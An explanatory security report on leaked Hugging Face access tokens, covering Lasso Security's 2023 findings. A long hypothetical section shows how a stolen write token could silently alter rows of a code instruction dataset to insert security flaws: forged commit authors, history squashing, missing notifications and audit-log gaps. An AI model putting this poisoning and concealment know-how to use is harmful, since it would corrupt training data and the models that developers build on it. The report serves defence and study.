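# Exposed Hugging Face access tokens with write access to popular models and datasets

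## How Hugging Face repositories and access tokens worked in 2023

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public website for sharing machine-learning models, datasets and small demo apps. Members let a program upload or download files by giving it an access token, a secret string that starts with hf_. Anyone who obtains the token can act in the member's name. Since late 2023, security researchers have repeatedly found working tokens in public places. Some had write access, which let the holder add, change or delete files in models and datasets that many other people reuse.

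When the first of these findings appeared, the Hub already had more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets, according to the security researcher Bar Lanyado (2023) in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*. Hugging Face has since reported over three million models, one million datasets and two million demo apps, which it calls Spaces.

### Repositories, commits and revisions

Every model, dataset and Space on the Hub has its own repository, which is a folder of files. Git, a program software developers have long used to work on shared code, tracks changes to the folder. A commit is a set of changes to files, which a user pushes, or uploads, from their own computer to the Hub. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* explains that the website shows a repository's past commits and what each one changed. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long string of letters and digits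 computed from the commit's content.

A repository can have several branches, which are parallel versions of the same files, and tags, which are labels that mark particular commits, such as releases. The default branch is called main. A program that downloads a dataset can specify a revision by branch, tag or commit hash. Otherwise, it gets whatever main contains at that moment, so two people who run the same script a week apart can receive different data.

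A user could change a repository's main branch by committing to it directly or by opening a pull request, a proposed change that waited for someone with write access to accept it. *HfApi Client*, the 2023 reference for Hugging Face's Python library, lists direct commits as the default. Pull requests were optional, so a person with write access could replace a file without a colleague's approval.

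Model weights and training data often run to gigabytes, too much for Git to handle well. The repository therefore holds only a small pointer file, and the data sits in separate storage, as Hugging Face's *Xet* describes. In 2023 the Hub used Git LFS for this, but it has since moved to its own system, Xet. According to GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage*, a pointer contains the format version, a hash of the real file, and the file's size. When someone edits a few rows of a large data file, the pointer's hash changes, but the pointer doesn't show which rows changed.

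### Code instruction datasets

Many of the Hub's datasets are for teaching models to write programs. Each row of a code instruction dataset typically pairs a request in ordinary language, such as "Write a function that sorts a list of strings by length", with a response containing the code. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), the source of that example, explains that developers first train a base model on a large amount of code, which gives it broad knowledge but does not make it good at doing what a user asks. They then train it further on pairs of instructions and responses. Some datasets have additional columns, such as *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), whose five million rows also include unit tests, the results of running the code, and another model's judgment of the answer.

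Individuals, research groups and companies publish these collections, and language models write much of the content. Code Alpaca, an early one by a developer named Chaudhary, has about 20,000 instructions, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). A stronger model generated it by expanding a small set of human-written examples. A later method, OSS-Instruct, gives a model real open-source code and asks it to write a matching request. *OctoPack* (2023) built its data from Git commits because each commit already pairs a code change with a person's short description of it. After strict filtering, its CommitPackFT dataset was two gigabytes and covered 277 languages.

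Other developers train on these datasets directly because it works and doesn't take much data. *OctoPack* used just 5,000 random samples of CommitPackFT for its own models. *OpenCodeInstruct* reports that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder models tuned on its rows beat the instruction-tuned versions of the same models on several coding benchmarks. Companies use such datasets too. *Granite Code Models* (2024), which describes a family of IBM models, lists CommitPackFT, Glaive-Code-Assistant-v3 and Self-OSS-Instruct-SC2 among the data for its instruction-tuned versions. It also says the choice of sources matters because most work on code instruction tuning relied on text from OpenAI's models, which restricts what many businesses can do with the result.

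### Accounts, organizations and roles

A repository's full name starts with its owner, which is either a person's account or an organization. Companies, universities and non-profits use organizations to keep their models and datasets in one place, and one person can belong to several. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles for members:

- **Read:** the member can see the organization's repositories, including private ones, and its settings.
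- **Contributor:** the member can also create repositories and modify those, but not anyone else's.
- **Write:** the member can create, delete or rename any repository in the organization and change the files in all of them.
- **Admin:** the member can do all of this and also manage the other members and the organization's profile.

The write role isn't limited by project, so a student who joins to fix one dataset can also alter the organization's most popular model. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) criticized this design in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* for giving members more power than their work requires.

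### What an access token does

An access token is a bearer credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving anything else. It works like a cloakroom ticket, which gets the coat for whoever hands it in.

Logging in to the website requires a password and, if the user has turned on two-factor authentication, a one-time code from their phone. According to Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)*, the code is required at every login. A program with a token skips the login, so neither the password nor the code protects the account against someone who has copied the token. The username doesn't protect it either. In the forum thread *Repo access with multiple HF accounts*, a member was puzzled that they could push to an organization while using the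 name of a personal account outside it. Someone replied that the name set in Git has nothing to do with the token, and that the token determines what the user may change.

In August, Hugging Face announced in *Important Git Authentication Changes* (2023) that it would stop accepting passwords for Git operations on October 1. Members would instead need a token or an SSH key, a cryptographic key that stays on the user's machine. The change was sensible on the whole, because a token is random, so nobody can guess it, and its owner can cancel it without changing the password. But more people now had to create tokens and store them somewhere.

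Hugging Face had three kinds of access token in 2023. A read token let its holder download everything its owner could see, including private repositories. A write token also let its holder change every repository its owner could write to. An organization token belonged to an organization instead of a person. Organization tokens were being phased out, and Hugging Face's *Login and logout* records that the login function in the Python library rejected them by 2023. Older documentation lists the organization token among the settings that any member with the read role could view, so a large organization might have had hundreds of people with access to the same token.

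According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a personal token allowed an action in an organization only if both the token's role and its owner's role there permitted it. This rule still holds for read and write tokens. A write token cannot change anything in an organization where its owner has only the read role, and a read token cannot change files anywhere, even if its owner is an admin.

In 2023, a member could not create a token limited to one repository or one organization. The forum user frisokingma asked how a company should manage without organization tokens, given that a personal token fails once the employee leaves. A staff member replied that narrower tokens were coming, and they arrived in 2024 as fine-grained tokens. In the meantime, he suggested a "machine user", a separate account for automated jobs. This could also limit the damage from a leak, because an account that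 belongs to only one organization can expose only that one.

### One token in one notebook

Suppose a researcher has a personal code instruction dataset on the Hub. She also has the write role in two organizations: her university laboratory, with 30 repositories, and a volunteer project, with 12. She wants to upload a new file to her own dataset each week from a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. She creates a write token and pastes it into the notebook's first cell.

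She had one repository in mind, and the token covers 43. The functions in the 2023 Python library, together with her roles, allow anyone who copies it to do the following:

- add, overwrite or delete files in all 43 repositories, with the changes going straight to main;
- create new repositories under her name or under either organization's name;
- rename repositories, or delete them, which the documentation warns is irreversible;
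- make a private repository public, or a public one private;
- create and delete branches and tags, although nobody can delete main;
- add, replace or delete the secrets stored in a Space, such as the keys it uses for other services;
- open pull requests and post comments that appear to come from her.

The holder can also download every private model and dataset that the laboratory and the project own, but cannot manage members, because the token's owner is not an admin. If the volunteer project had made her a contributor instead, the token could change only the repositories she had created there, though the laboratory would be just as exposed.

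Neither organization has done anything wrong in this story. The laboratory's administrators may not know the notebook exists, and they cannot find the token by checking their own code.

### How tokens leak, and why deleting the file is not enough

Most leaks come from carelessness. The quickest way to make a script work is to write the token into it, and Hugging Face's own example of loading a private model does this, with a placeholder for the token. Anyone who publishes such a script with a real token in it also publishes the token. Notebooks carry the same risk, since people share them as tutorials. In 2023 the Python library offered a safer method, a login box that saved the token on the machine so that it didn't have to appear in a notebook cell.

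Tokens are also commonly stored in configuration files. In its instructions for the October 2023 change, Hugging Face showed members how to put the token in a repository's Git URL, which Git saves as plain text in the project folder. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for credentials, says developers also paste keys into shell histories, example repositories and quick demos. It counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, about the same as the year before.

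Container images are a less obvious place for tokens to leak. An image packages an application with everything it needs to run, and developers often publish their images on Docker Hub. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, describes how leaks usually happen. A developer keeps passwords and tokens in a settings file named .env, then copies the whole project folder, including that file, into the image. Secrets also turn up in the Dockerfile, the list of build instructions, parts of which anyone can read on the image's public page. For *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026), the security firm Binarly tested credentials from Docker Hub and found that 199 still worked, including 23 Hugging Face tokens.

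To disable a leaked token, its owner has to delete or refresh it in their Hugging Face account settings. Deleting the file that contains the token leaves it valid, because its validity depends on Hugging Face's records. The token also stays in the repository's history, since Git keeps earlier versions of files, and other people may already have copied it. Logging out only removes the token from the user's own machine.

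Many people never cancel an exposed token. Morag found that some developers removed an exposed secret within a day or two, but in most cases left the key working. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that 64% of credentials of all kinds that were valid when the company found them in 2022 still worked four years later. The report attributes this to teams' fear of breaking a running system. An owner who has used one token in a notebook, a server and a nightly upload job has to replace it in all three places, and may not remember where they are. Hugging Face advises members to create a separate token for each use, so they can cancel one and leave the others working.

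## November 2023: Lasso Security finds 1,681 working tokens

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security, a startup in Tel Aviv, searched the Hub and GitHub for Hugging Face tokens that people had published by mistake. They found 1,681 that still worked. In a report published on December 4, Lanyado wrote that some of them gave full control over repositories belonging to Meta and to the research groups behind Bloom and Pythia, two widely used open language models.

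Lasso sells security products for language models. Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that the company had come out of "stealth mode" only on November 20, with $6 million from investors. Lanyado's report advises organizations to adopt a security product designed for AI models, and the page ends with a button for booking a demonstration. Lasso's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the report's more dramatic sentences, but probably not of its count, which Hugging Face did not dispute when it publicly acknowledged the exposed tokens.

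### How the researchers searched

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, had recently listed ten security risks for applications built on language models. Lanyado wanted to know whether exposed tokens could lead to three of them: tampering with components that other people build on, poisoning of training data, and theft of models.

The researchers first searched GitHub for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. GitHub reported about 2,400 results but displayed only the first 100, so they split the search into many narrower ones, each for tokens that began with particular characters. Each search then returned few enough results to read in full. The Hub was harder to search because it could match only literal text, not a format, and it returned near misses along with the true matches.

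Lanyado writes that, after some adjustments, the team found all the tokens on both sites, but he doesn't explain how he knows there were no more. The study also left out other places where tokens leak, such as container images, so 1,681 is best read as a minimum.

A string that looks like a token may be a made-up example, or its owner may have cancelled it. To find out, the team sent each string to the Hub's identity endpoint, a web address where a program can look up which account a token belongs to. For a working token, the reply contained:

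- the owner's username and email address;
- the organizations the owner belonged to, and the owner's role in each;
- the token's own role.

Developers use this endpoint to check that they have logged in to the right account, but it is equally useful to someone who has stolen a token. The reply contains both roles that determine what a token can change in an organization, so the researchers could tell whether a change was likely to work without attempting it. They also used the replies to list every model and dataset, public or private, that each owner could reach.

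A secondhand news summary, *Meta AI Models' Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach* (2023), gives a total of 1,976 tokens before testing, so about 85% of them worked. It lists 1,326 tokens on GitHub and 370 on the Hub, which is 15 more than the 1,681 working tokens, perhaps because a few appeared on both sites. The summary wrongly credits Meta with Bloom and Pythia, so its figures need some caution. If they are roughly right, more than three-quarters of the leaks were on GitHub, which Hugging Face doesn't run.

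### What the tokens gave access to

According to Lanyado, the tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations. The consequences may have been small for many of them, because a read token exposes nothing new if all of an organization's repositories are public.

Write access was less common. Lanyado reports that 655 users' tokens had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organization's repositories. The other 578 could presumably change only what was in their owners' personal accounts, but that still puts other people at risk because developers reuse some datasets that individuals publish. Lanyado doesn't say how many organizations the 77 tokens covered, and the number may not be 77, since a token can cover several organizations or the same one as another token.

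Some journalists misreported the 655 users as 655 organizations. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported that "655 organizations' tokens had write permissions". BankInfoSecurity's *API Flaws Put AI Models at Risk of Data Poisoning* (2023) stated that the vast majority of the 723 accounts had write permissions, apparently from comparing 655 with 723. A later article, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, put the number of organization accounts at "over 600", which looks like the same mistake. The mistake is easy to make because Lanyado introduces the 655 with "among these accounts" just after mentioning the 723 organizations. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* avoided it by quoting the full sentence.

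Lanyado reports read and write access to three organizations that publish well-known models, but the tokens for Google, Microsoft and VMware gave more limited access.

| Organization | What the exposed tokens allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 2) | Reading and writing | Lanyado |
| BigScience (Bloom) | Reading and writing | Lanyado |
| EleutherAI (Pythia) | Reading and writing | Lanyado |
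| Google | Reading, and creating new repositories | BankInfoSecurity |
| Microsoft | Reading, including private models and datasets | *Meta AI Models’ Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach* |
| VMware | Reading, including private models and datasets | *Meta AI Models’ Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach* |

The Google token's owner had the contributor role. Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that an attacker could have used the token to publish a new, malicious model under Google's name. The attacker could not have changed Google's existing models unless the token's owner had created them.

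According to the secondhand summary, the team also found several Meta tokens, only one of which could write to the Llama repositories, and two tokens that could write to Pythia and Bloom. If that is right, about three tokens gave control over three of the best-known families of open models. Lanyado also lists full access to Hugging Face's own repositories among the key findings, but gives no details.

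The team could also write to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Lanyado does not name the datasets or their owners, so readers cannot tell whether any was a code instruction dataset. He does not report altering any of them. BankInfoSecurity reported that hundreds of thousands of users downloaded these datasets each month, but there may have been fewer users than downloads, since one automated job may fetch the same dataset every night.

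Lanyado writes that his team was able to "steal" (his quotation marks) over ten thousand private models. CloudTweaks (2023), in a reprint of a VentureBeat article, explains that Lasso had the opportunity to take the models. The only download Lanyado documents is of a private Microsoft model.

Lanyado adds that the ten thousand models were "associated with" over 2,500 datasets, but doesn't explain what this means. The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* interprets it to mean that the team could access the datasets too, which is plausible. Lanyado thinks people overlook data theft, and he proposed that OWASP rename its "Model Theft" risk to include datasets.

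### A test repository in Meta's account

To demonstrate write access, the team used one of the tokens to create a model repository in meta-llama, the organization where Meta publishes its Llama models. Lanyado's screenshots show a search there for a model called "test" finding nothing, the team creating a repository with that name, and the same search then finding it.

Creating the repository proves that someone outside Meta could publish under Meta's name, but it does not by itself prove that they could have changed Llama 2, because a contributor could also have created it. The role returned by the identity endpoint is good evidence that they could have, since the Hub uses those roles to decide what to allow. The researchers could have removed the remaining doubt only by changing a file that many people download, and they were right not to do that.

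The team created a test repository in another company's account, which was already more than a passive check. Security Boulevard reports that Lasso contacted the organizations after running the research.

Lanyado's warnings go well beyond what his team demonstrated. He writes that an attacker could turn existing models into "malicious entities" and affect millions of users. The attacker would have to make a harmful change that the owners failed to notice, and people would then have to download the changed version and use it in a way that let it do damage. The study did not test any of these steps. The "millions" figure is based on past downloads, and changing a model does not affect copies that people have already saved. The team also had write access to the 14 datasets, but it did not test whether altering them would have affected any model.

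The study also contains no evidence that anyone else had used the tokens. According to CloudTweaks, Lasso helped Hugging Face "dodge a potentially devastating attack", but neither that article nor Lanyado's report describes an attacker. Lanyado also doesn't say how long the tokens had been public, or whether anyone checked the repositories for earlier tampering. Anyone could have found the tokens, so the absence of a known attack is only mildly reassuring.

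### Deprecated tokens that still worked

Most of what Lasso found resulted from users' mistakes, but one problem, involving organization tokens, was in Hugging Face's own system. Hugging Face's documentation described these tokens as deprecated, a term for software features that developers advise against using and intend to remove, but that may still work in the meantime.

SecurityWeek reports that the Python library began to refuse these tokens during Lasso's investigation, but Hugging Face had already documented the refusal in an older version. The check was weak because it ran on the user's own computer as part of an open-source library, and anyone can edit their copy.

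Lanyado's team slightly changed the login function to accept organization tokens, then connected to the Hub with tokens they had found in public code. They could read but not write, and they downloaded the private Microsoft model.

A check on the user's computer can help an honest developer who has pasted in the wrong kind of token, but an attacker can remove it. Only a check on Hugging Face's servers can keep an attacker out, and the servers were blocking writes with these tokens but still allowing reads.

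This may have been deliberate. The staff member who promised frisokingma narrower tokens also wrote that Hugging Face would not completely remove support for organization tokens until the narrower ones had shipped. Some companies presumably still had programs that would have broken if support had ended sooner. But an administrator who knew that organization tokens were deprecated, and that the library rejected them, could reasonably have assumed that an old one in a public file was harmless.

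After Lasso reported the problem, Hugging Face stopped accepting organization tokens for reading too. The change was in place by the time Lanyado published, before the replacement tokens arrived in 2024. Lanyado searched for both organization and personal tokens but doesn't say how many of the 1,681 belonged to organizations.

### Who should have caught the leaks?

The identity endpoint had given Lasso the token owners' email addresses. Lanyado writes that the team informed all the affected users and organizations and advised them to revoke their tokens and delete them from their code. Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others did both on the same day. That is unusually fast, since many people leave exposed credentials working for years.

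These companies have large security departments, but Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that they had not known the tokens were public. This is not very surprising, since employees' tokens can leak from files the company doesn't monitor. Lanyado told Security Boulevard that research and development teams at large companies put new applications into use every day, and that the companies need to track how those teams use AI tools.

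Hugging Face told TechTarget that all the tokens Lasso had detected were now invalid, but did not make clear how many it had cancelled and how many their owners had. It blamed the exposure on "users posting their tokens" on the Hub, GitHub and other sites, and advised against publishing tokens on any code-hosting platform. It said companies on its paid Enterprise Hub would get finer control over what their tokens could do. It also said it would work on detecting malicious behavior and was working with GitHub and similar sites to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

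Lanyado partly blamed Hugging Face, writing that it and similar platforms "aren't taking active actions for securing their users exposed tokens". He wanted Hugging Face to search constantly for exposed tokens and either cancel them or notify their owners. GitHub already did something similar, cancelling any of its own tokens that someone pushed to a public repository.

Hugging Face was right that its users had published the tokens. Lanyado did not deny this, and he too advised developers to stop writing tokens into their code. But people who publish a token by accident usually don't know they have, so this advice does little about tokens that are already public. Hugging Face was in a much better position to find those. Several hundred were apparently in files on the Hub, where Lasso found them with the Hub's search function and tested them with its identity endpoint. Hugging Face could have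 run the same check on its own files at any time, without the limits of the search page.

Tokens on GitHub were harder for Hugging Face to deal with, because it had to either get GitHub's cooperation or search the site from outside. Lasso, a small startup, had just shown that an outside search was possible by doing one within a month.

Automatic cancellation stops any program that depends on the token, and the program's owner may not know why. That is presumably why Lanyado offered notification as an alternative. Still, cancellation seems the better choice for a write token that anyone can read. The owner can fix a broken upload job with a new token. With notification, an owner who misses the email may leave a stranger able to change their repositories for years.

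Finer permissions reduce what a thief can do with a leaked token, but they don't make a leak less likely or help detect one. Hugging Face's statement also mentioned them only for companies, while two of the three organizations where Lasso reported full access, BigScience and EleutherAI, were research groups.

Hugging Face adopted the milder half of Lanyado's suggestion the following year. In September, Hugging Face (2024) announced that it was scanning each new or modified file that users pushed to the Hub and emailing them when it found a secret that still worked. The work with GitHub took longer to show results. GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025), published that January, lists Hugging Face user tokens among the credentials covered. By August 2026, Hugging Face also let anyone who found a leaked token cancel it, even without rights over the account it belonged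 to.

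## How a stolen write token could alter a code dataset unnoticed

Lasso's researchers could write to 14 popular datasets but did not report altering any of them, so their study doesn't show how the Hub would have handled a malicious edit. Most of that can be inferred from Hugging Face's documentation.

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a code instruction dataset with 80,000 rows in one file, stored in Parquet, a compressed format for large tables. A member leaks a write token, and a stranger finds it. The stranger downloads the file, rewrites the answers in 250 rows so that the code still works but has a security flaw, and uploads the result under the same filename.

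### Replacing the file

The upload goes straight to main, so the new file becomes the current version at once, without anyone else's approval.

On GitHub, the laboratory could have prevented this. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a repository's owner can require pushes to an important branch to meet conditions, such as passing automatic checks. The owner can also stop collaborators from deleting the branch or force-pushing to it, which means replacing its history. The feature is free for public repositories. Hugging Face does not appear to offer an equivalent, so a laboratory that wants a second person to see every change has to rely on its members to open pull requests. Someone with a stolen write token could skip that step and push changes directly.

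The storage system for large files has its own access check, but this doesn't stop someone with a stolen write token either. According to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*, a program that uploads a large file must first ask the Hub for a second, short-lived token, which works for only one repository and one branch. The Hub gives this second token to anyone whose access token can write to that repository.

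The Hub also scans every commit. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) lists scans for known malware, for passwords and tokens, and for harmful code in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens it. These scans are unlikely to flag the new file because the flawed code is text in a table. It doesn't match known malware, contains no passwords or tokens, and doesn't run when someone opens the dataset.

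### The name on the commit

A dataset's commit list shows an author for each change. If someone with a stolen write token uses Hugging Face's Python library, the commit appears under the token owner's account, so they don't have to forge anything.

Someone who uses Git directly can put a different name on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who can push to a repository but does not check who wrote the commits. In its example, a user commits under Elon Musk's name and email address and pushes to GitHub, which links the commit to Musk's profile. Hugging Face points out that someone with stolen credentials can impersonate another person in any repository those credentials can change.

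Someone using a stolen write token could mislead an investigation by putting the laboratory director's name on the commit. The laboratory might then revoke the director's tokens and leave the stolen one working.

If the commit carries the name of the member who leaked the token, that member is best placed to notice it, because they know they didn't make it. But they would have to look at the commit history and remember what they had uploaded. In a laboratory where a scheduled job uploads a new file every week under the same account, probably nobody remembers individual commits.

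### What a visitor to the page sees

Git can show which lines changed in a small text file, such as the dataset's description, but for a large data file it can compare only the pointers. In this example, the pointer's hash would be completely different and the size might change by a few kilobytes.

The new hash doesn't show how much changed, because editing one character and replacing every row both produce a hash unrelated to the old one. The owner would also get a new hash after sorting the rows differently or saving the same table with another compression setting. To see what changed, a visitor has to download both versions and compare them with their own program.

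Commit messages don't help much, because whoever makes the commit writes the message. Even honest messages often contain little detail. Hugging Face's *Commit History* page for a text dataset maintained by the user Skylion007 includes entries that record only the upload of part 0 or part 1 of the dataset. A similar message on the stranger's commit would look normal.

If a stranger uses a stolen token to change only the data file, the dataset keeps its name, owner, license, description and download count. People rely on these details when they decide what to trust. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reused models from the Hub, and almost all said that popularity mattered to them. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good one to try first. Several preferred models from leading technology companies, partly because they believed those companies cleaned their data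 carefully. The interviews were about models, but people probably choose datasets in much the same way.

An attacker's commit would change the dataset's "last modified" date, which the Python library's documentation defines as the date of the latest commit. A recent date is a useful clue if nobody has touched the dataset for two years, but less useful if its owner updates it often. Correcting a typo in the description also changes the date.

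### Who gets a message

Members of an organization automatically watch all its repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, watchers hear about new pull requests, discussions and comments, but the list does not include commits. In *Is that possible?*, a forum thread started by JoonSumisu, another user confirms that watching an organization doesn't reveal new uploads or changes unless they came through a pull request. A stranger who uses a stolen write token to overwrite a file directly therefore triggers no notification, even though a colleague's pull request would notify the whole organization.

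Following an account is a separate feature, and followers may see the update. Hugging Face's *[FEEDBACK] Follow* says that a follower's home feed shows an account's recent public activity, including updates to datasets. Users can also switch to a feed of their own activity, where the member whose token leaked might find an update they never made. In both feeds, the entry appears among many others and looks the same as one for a legitimate update.

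Webhooks, which are automatic messages that the Hub sends to a web address when something happens in a repository, are more reliable evidence of a change. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, any user can set one up for any repository, including other people's. After a commit to main, the message gives the branch's old and new commit hashes. An attacker cannot retract a message that has already reached someone else's server, so it is good evidence of when the file changed and what the previous version was.

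A webhook can alert users to the edit only if someone set it up beforehand, and someone must then look into the change. The default limit of 1,000 messages a day is more than enough to follow one dataset. Hugging Face also suggests using webhooks to train a new model whenever a dataset changes. A user who did this without checking the data first would automatically train on the altered rows.

Organizations on the paid Team and Enterprise plans also have an audit log, which records who did what and when, along with a location and an anonymized IP address. However, the log may not reveal an intruder's changes to a dataset. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* included a list described as covering every event type, and it had no event for a commit, a push or a squash, which merges a branch's commits into one.

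The audit log would record other things a thief might do, such as creating, deleting or moving a repository, making a private one public, changing a Space's secrets, or deleting a large file from storage. But replacing a single data file apparently would not leave an entry. Hugging Face presumably has its own server records of which token made each upload and from where, but an ordinary member cannot read them.

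A user who found a flawed answer might report it in the dataset's discussion section. Hugging Face lets anyone with write access to a repository edit other people's comments and lock discussions to new comments. The stranger could therefore interfere with the report, though probably not before the Hub had notified the laboratory's members. The user might also notice that their comment had been changed.

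### Erasing the history

The original file is still in the repository's history, where the laboratory can find and restore it, but the stranger could try to remove it from there.

Hugging Face's Python library has a function that squashes a branch, permanently replacing all its commits with a single one that contains the current files. People usually use it to save space, because each saved version of a large model can take up several gigabytes. A forum reply in *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* calls squashing a "power-user method" for reducing the number of commits, and says that repositories on the Hub are meant to keep their history.

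After a squash, a visitor can no longer see when the data file changed or open the previous version. But the squash itself is easy to see. In the repository *test-squash*, by the user meganariley, the history contains one commit, described in its message as a squash of the main branch. The same message and date appear next to every file.

A squashed commit history should make a regular user of the dataset curious, but it isn't proof of an attack. The *Commit History* page for a large English text dataset on Hugging Face shows that the company's own staff squashed one of the dataset's branches.

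The Hub accepts Git force-pushes, which can also rewrite a repository's history. The third-party tool hfutils, for example, returns a Hub repository to an earlier commit by resetting a local copy and force-pushing it. Owners can use this to undo a bad upload, but someone with a stolen write token could force-push too. A force-push wouldn't necessarily leave the message that a squash does.

Neither method can attach an old commit hash to new data. Git calculates each hash from the commit's content and the hashes of the commits before it, so a rewritten history has new hashes. A user who has pinned a commit hash from before the edit will receive either the original file or an error.

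Which of these they receive depends on whether the Hub still has the old commit. In version control systems like this, a commit that no branch or tag leads to can eventually be deleted. DoltHub (2026), whose database software stores its history the same way Git does, gives saving disk space as one of two reasons to squash. Squashing affects only one branch, so a tag on an old release would normally protect that release, but someone with a write token can delete tags too.

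Hugging Face does not seem to have published how long it keeps commits after a squash removes them from a branch's history. Complaints on its forum suggest that the files themselves can survive for a while. In *Large LFS usage despite super_squash_history*, a user reports that a repository took up just as much storage several days after a squash. In *Unable to free up storage*, another user suspects that the old files remain because of a separate branch, where the Hub automatically keeps a Parquet version of each dataset. If that is right, the laboratory might be able to recover its original file from that branch. These are users' guesses about storage usage, so a laboratory would be unwise to depend on them instead of keeping its own copy.

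An attacker who wants the change to last may have good reason not to squash the commit history. One more upload in a list of forty attracts little attention, but if the whole list disappears, people may ask why, and programs that request an old version may fail.

### What a signature would prove

Commit signing is the standard defense against false author names. An author creates a pair of cryptographic keys, uploads the public key to their Hugging Face account, and keeps the private key on their own computer to sign each commit. The Hub checks each signature against the public key and labels the commit "verified" if they match and "unverified" if they don't. Unsigned commits get no label.

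In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues copied the histories of 63,182 model repositories and found signed commits in only 132 of them, or 0.21%. Only two organizations verified by Hugging Face had any repositories with signed commits. The broad write role, which the study also criticized, made this worse because many members of an organization could change a given model and users had almost no way to check who had.

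A later study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), counted signed commits in about 100,000 model repositories that were active in 2023. Of their 2.02 million commits that year, about 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of the signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits.

The study compared the Hub with three sites for sharing other kinds of software. On Maven Central, which distributes Java packages and requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed in 2023. The other two sites, where signing was optional, had rates of 1% or less. News of major attacks did not measurably change how often people signed. The study concluded that a site's own rules affect signing rates most, and Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing. Both studies looked only at models, so the rate for datasets is unknown, but there is no obvious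 reason for it to be much higher.

If the laboratory had signed all its commits, the stranger could not have produced the owner's signature, because the token doesn't contain the private key. The documented way to add a new key to the owner's account is through the website's settings page, which requires a login. A valid signature from the owner's key would therefore be good evidence that the owner made the commit, rather than someone who found the token in a notebook.

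The Hub would still accept the stranger's unsigned commit. Signing would protect only users who knew that this laboratory signed everything and who refused any unsigned version. Signatures are also difficult to check outside the website. Hugging Face says in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys* that it does not publish members' public keys, and Git's own verification command often can't confirm a signature without them. Schorlemmer and colleagues asked Hugging Face's engineers for access to the keys, but the engineers declined.

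A signature also doesn't show whether the data is safe, because an owner can sign a file without noticing that it contains flawed code. And if malware on the owner's computer stole the token, it may have taken the private key too.

The "verified" label now seems to also cover commits that the Hub signs on a user's behalf, which makes it less useful. The squash in meganariley's repository has the label, but the user cannot have signed it, because the Hub's servers create squashes and don't have the user's private key. Presumably the Hub signed it, as GitHub does for changes that people make on its website, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*.

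This explanation also fits Skylion007's dataset, where the newer commits are verified and the older ones are not. Schorlemmer and colleagues found only 1,240 signatures. They would surely have found far more if the Hub had already been signing commits for its users in 2023, so the practice probably started later.

If the Hub signs every commit that arrives through its Python library, it would also sign one made with a stolen token. The label on a signed commit would then show only that the commit came from someone with a working token for that account. Visitors could easily take it as proof that the owner had made the change. Hugging Face encourages this reading by telling users in its instructions that a commit needs their own key to get the label.

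### Finding 250 rows among 80,000

A careful user who reads some of the data can find the flawed answers only if the sample includes altered rows. These make up 250 of the 80,000 rows, or about 0.31%, so a row picked at random has a 99.69% chance of being untouched. The chance that a random sample of *n* rows contains at least one altered row is therefore about 1 − (1 − 0.003125)ⁿ.

This formula optimistically assumes that the reader recognizes every flaw. The stranger wrote the code to work, and many security flaws are hard to see even for experienced programmers. The last column below shows the chance of success for a reader who recognizes only half of the flawed answers they read.

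| Rows read | Chance that the sample contains an altered row | Chance that the reader recognizes one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 14% |
| 500 | 79% | 54% |
| 960 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,920 | 99.8% | 95% |

Many people would read fewer than 100 rows before using a popular dataset, and even someone who read 100 would miss the change about three times out of four. Reading 960 rows at two minutes each would take 32 hours.

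A sample of 500 rows would contain one or two altered answers on average, and a reader who spots one may not suspect an attack. Language models write many of these answers and make mistakes, so one insecure answer looks like an ordinary error. The reader might delete that row and use the rest.

Reading rows would be more likely to reveal the changes if the user knew where to look. If all 250 altered rows were among the 2,000 that deal with database queries, one in eight of those would be flawed, and a random sample of 23 of them would include at least one flawed row 95% of the time. But a user with no reason to suspect database queries would not know to start there.

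Comparing files is far easier. Anyone who kept a copy from before the edit, or just its hash, can hash the current file and see that it has changed. With the full older copy, a short program can list the 250 changed rows, probably within minutes, without analyzing the code for security flaws.

A hash check can reveal the edit only if the hash was recorded before the edit. The Hub's pointer now contains the altered file's hash, so a download of that file will match it. Checking against the current pointer can therefore detect a damaged download, but not a file that someone replaced on purpose.

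A different hash also does not show who changed the file or why. The laboratory may have made a legitimate correction, which only its members can confirm. A user who finds 250 changed answers, each with a similar new weakness, has good reason to ask them.

### How silent is "silent"?

The Hub would not alert the laboratory to the edit. As far as the documentation shows, it would not email members, require a colleague to approve the change, or record it in the audit log. The dataset would look familiar to visitors, apart from a new date.

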